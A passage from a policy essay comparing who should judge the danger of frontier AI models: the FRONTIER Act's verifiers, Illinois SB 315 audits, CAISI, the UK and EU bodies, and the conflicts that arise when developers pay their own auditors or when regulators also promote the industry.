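The bill's standard is also weaker than it sounds. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would therefore have to estimate how much good the model might do, and the developer would have many arguments to offer on that question. The NRC does not consider even cost when it decides what "adequate protection" requires. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very useful model could pass with a level of danger that would disqualify a less useful one.

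The bill has moved slowly. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan outlined a stronger version that would expand verification and let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, much as Fathom had asked (Broadband Breakfast, *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026). Ten days later, she still hadn't released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

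The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports support in both parties for compulsory safety rules, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a Republican president. In the autumn, Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation.

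### Audits required by law

Illinois has gone further than Congress. With SB 315, it became the first state to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will check whether each developer follows its own safeguards.

Compliance auditors have a narrower question to answer than a FRONTIER Act verifier would. A developer with a weak safety plan can pass a compliance audit by following the plan faithfully. The federal bill calls for a yearly compliance audit of large developers and, for the very largest, verification of whether their safeguards are good enough.

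Compliance audits are still useful because auditors know how to do them and developers do break promises. For example, OpenAI's account of GPT-6.1 Astra left it unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the model. An auditor could find out from meeting minutes, without having to judge how dangerous the model was.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines a similar audit requirement in a plan OpenAI published in June 2026. She notes that the requirement depends on a supply of qualified auditors that doesn't yet exist. The audits also wouldn't test whether the developer had left important facts out of its public reports.

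Congress could override the Illinois law, SB 315, before the first audit. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new audit-related duties on AI developers, and its sponsors list SB 315 in their summary as one of the laws the bill was aimed at. Trahan's November outline would let stronger state laws remain in force.

### Public bodies

The United States government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it has no power to block a release. Congress has not formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of a broader AI bill would have established the centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for it.

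OpenAI's June plan would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, once the centre had enough staff. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would still decide whether to release a model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

Khan accepts that there is good reason to avoid a single government gatekeeper, but she thinks this design is weakest against the most serious dangers. Developers could still release a model after a warning was published, and a later lawsuit couldn't undo a catastrophe. The deadline also means that developers would face the least scrutiny when CAISI was busiest. MMS had a similar problem with its 30-day limit for reviewing exploration plans, though those plans at least needed approval.

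Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed a stronger system, which it compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. The government would be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed going further with renewable federal charters for AI companies. Her proposal would require high-risk systems to be tested in isolated government facilities and would let federal inspectors order an emergency shutdown.

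Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before and after release, but it relies on developers' cooperation. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and access to a model. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The usual argument for having a government agency judge AI danger is that it doesn't need the developer's business. It can also use secret intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks. The main objection is that an agency may lack the capacity, because it would have to compete with developers' salaries and hire many of their former staff. Khan thinks this makes it almost unavoidable that people will move between the agency and developers, so the agency would need strict rules on conflicts of interest and on how soon people may switch.

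She also questions whether the United States needs private assessors. Governments usually license them when there are too many companies to inspect directly, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff might be able to start sooner and would not depend on the developers for fees.

Earlier research suggests dividing the work between public bodies and private firms. In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in other industries to find out when governments do the checking themselves. They considered the severity of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the cost of verifying a company's claims. They concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public supervision could audit governance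 and security, and run tests that need only a model's ordinary outputs.

This division fits the problems with private auditors fairly well, because it gives the auditors the questions that outsiders can most easily check. But Stein and colleagues also thought a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees, as in nuclear safety. Their cases came from industries whose risks were better understood than AI's, so those cases can't show how well such a staff would judge AI.

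### The answers side by side

The table gives the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 and Hassabis's industry body as he proposed it.

| Judge | Who appoints it | Who pays | What it may see | Can it stop a release? | Who can abolish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety committee | The company | The company | Potentially everything | Sometimes | The company, usually |
| Embedded evaluator | The company, by agreement | Depends on the agreement | What the company allows | No | The company |
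| Auditor under the White House accord | The company | The company | What the company allows | No | The company |
| Industry-run body | Industry and public board members | AI companies | Models up to 30 days before release | Only once review is compulsory | Its members, while it is voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act verifier | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Whatever it reasonably needs | No, but the Commerce Secretary can | Congress; the department can revoke a licence |
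| Auditor under Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | What it needs to check compliance | No | Illinois, or Congress by overriding state law |
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | No | The administration |
| UK AI Security Institute | The government | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | No | The government |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | Taxpayers | What the law lets it demand | Not in advance, but the Commission can withdraw a model | The Commission can reorganise it; its legal powers need a new law to remove |

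The columns on access and abolition depend on each other. A judge with no legal right to see a model can lose access without being abolished, because the developer can stop cooperating. CAISI is vulnerable to both the companies it tests and the administration it serves. A law could give it some protection from both.

The Commerce Secretary and the European Commission could act only after finding a serious risk, so they would have to prove that a model was dangerous. Under a licensing system like the NRC's, the developer would have to prove that the model was safe. The side with the burden of proof will often lose when nobody can measure the danger well.

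### Judges paid by those they judge

In several of these arrangements, the developer pays its own judge. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities they created from home loans and could switch agencies if they disliked the result. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

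The ratings also relied on poor models of the housing market, so payment wasn't the only cause. Better evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Under the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy.

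Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much payment alone mattered. It would also be harder to repeat for AI, because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is, whereas a second inspector can measure the smoke from a chimney again.

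Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer and its compliance auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the audit fee may not depend on the result. A verifier can also lose its licence if models it approved prove to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a financial reason to report problems.

Whether that reason is strong enough depends partly on how many clients the verifier has. Suppose it has four, all paying the same fee, and one will leave if it gets a bad report. A bad report would cost the verifier a quarter of its income, while a lenient one would cost it all of its income, but only if the department discovered the fault and revoked the licence. A verifier that cared only about money would be lenient unless it thought the chance of revocation was above 25%. With two clients, the threshold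 would be 50%. With one, losing the client would be as bad as losing the licence, so the threat of revocation would not deter the verifier from being lenient.

Most verifiers would have few clients because there are so few frontier developers. A verifier may also care about its honour or its other business, and it has less reason to please a developer that can't easily leave. Regulators could make developers keep a verifier for a fixed term, or assign verifiers and pay them from a common fund, as in Gujarat. The industry would still pay, but no developer could reward or punish its own verifier.

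### Public bodies that also promote AI

A government evaluator doesn't depend on developers' fees, but its parent department may want the industry to grow. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, the department told it to evaluate models for security risks. The department also gave CAISI the promotional task of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. If CAISI published a damaging report on an American model, the report could help foreign officials argue for rules that CAISI is supposed to resist.

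CAISI doesn't have a full dual mandate because it can't set or enforce limits. The FRONTIER Act would bring Commerce much closer to the old AEC, because the department would continue to promote American business while licensing the verifiers and deciding whether to suspend a model. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would run the licensing system, but the Commerce Secretary would appoint that official and sign any emergency order. BSEE had roughly the same separation, with different officials under one Secretary. Trahan's revised plan would also keep the new office in Commerce.

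The White House's Super Intelligence Force has a similar mix of aims. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes Trump's instruction to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in the technology. The force also has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Its chairman, Jay Clayton, said its first meeting in October had set out a path to make sure the companies implement the accord. Earlier that month, El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found nothing that gave the force a role in enforcing it.

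Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment. In February 2025, the government renamed the institute and, in the same statement, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using the company's models in public services. The institute was already testing Anthropic's models. The agreement gave the department more to lose from a bad result, though it doesn't show that the institute's tests became more lenient.

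The European AI Office comes closest to having a real dual mandate. It helps enforce the rules on advanced models, but also has staff who support AI research and encourage European companies to use the technology. However, most of the models it judges come from American companies, so promoting European industry gives it less reason to be lenient with them. It might be too strict with foreign rivals, or too lenient with a European developer such as Mistral.

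A government could reduce the conflict by having a department that doesn't promote AI judge the danger. New York's RAISE Act places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Officials there know how to supervise large companies, but they would have to find AI experts elsewhere. Congress could instead create an independent commission, as it did for nuclear power, although after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

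Under the FRONTIER Act, GAO would report to Congress every year on how independent the private verifiers were from the AI industry. The bill doesn't direct GAO to examine whether the Commerce Department's own interest in the industry affects its decisions.
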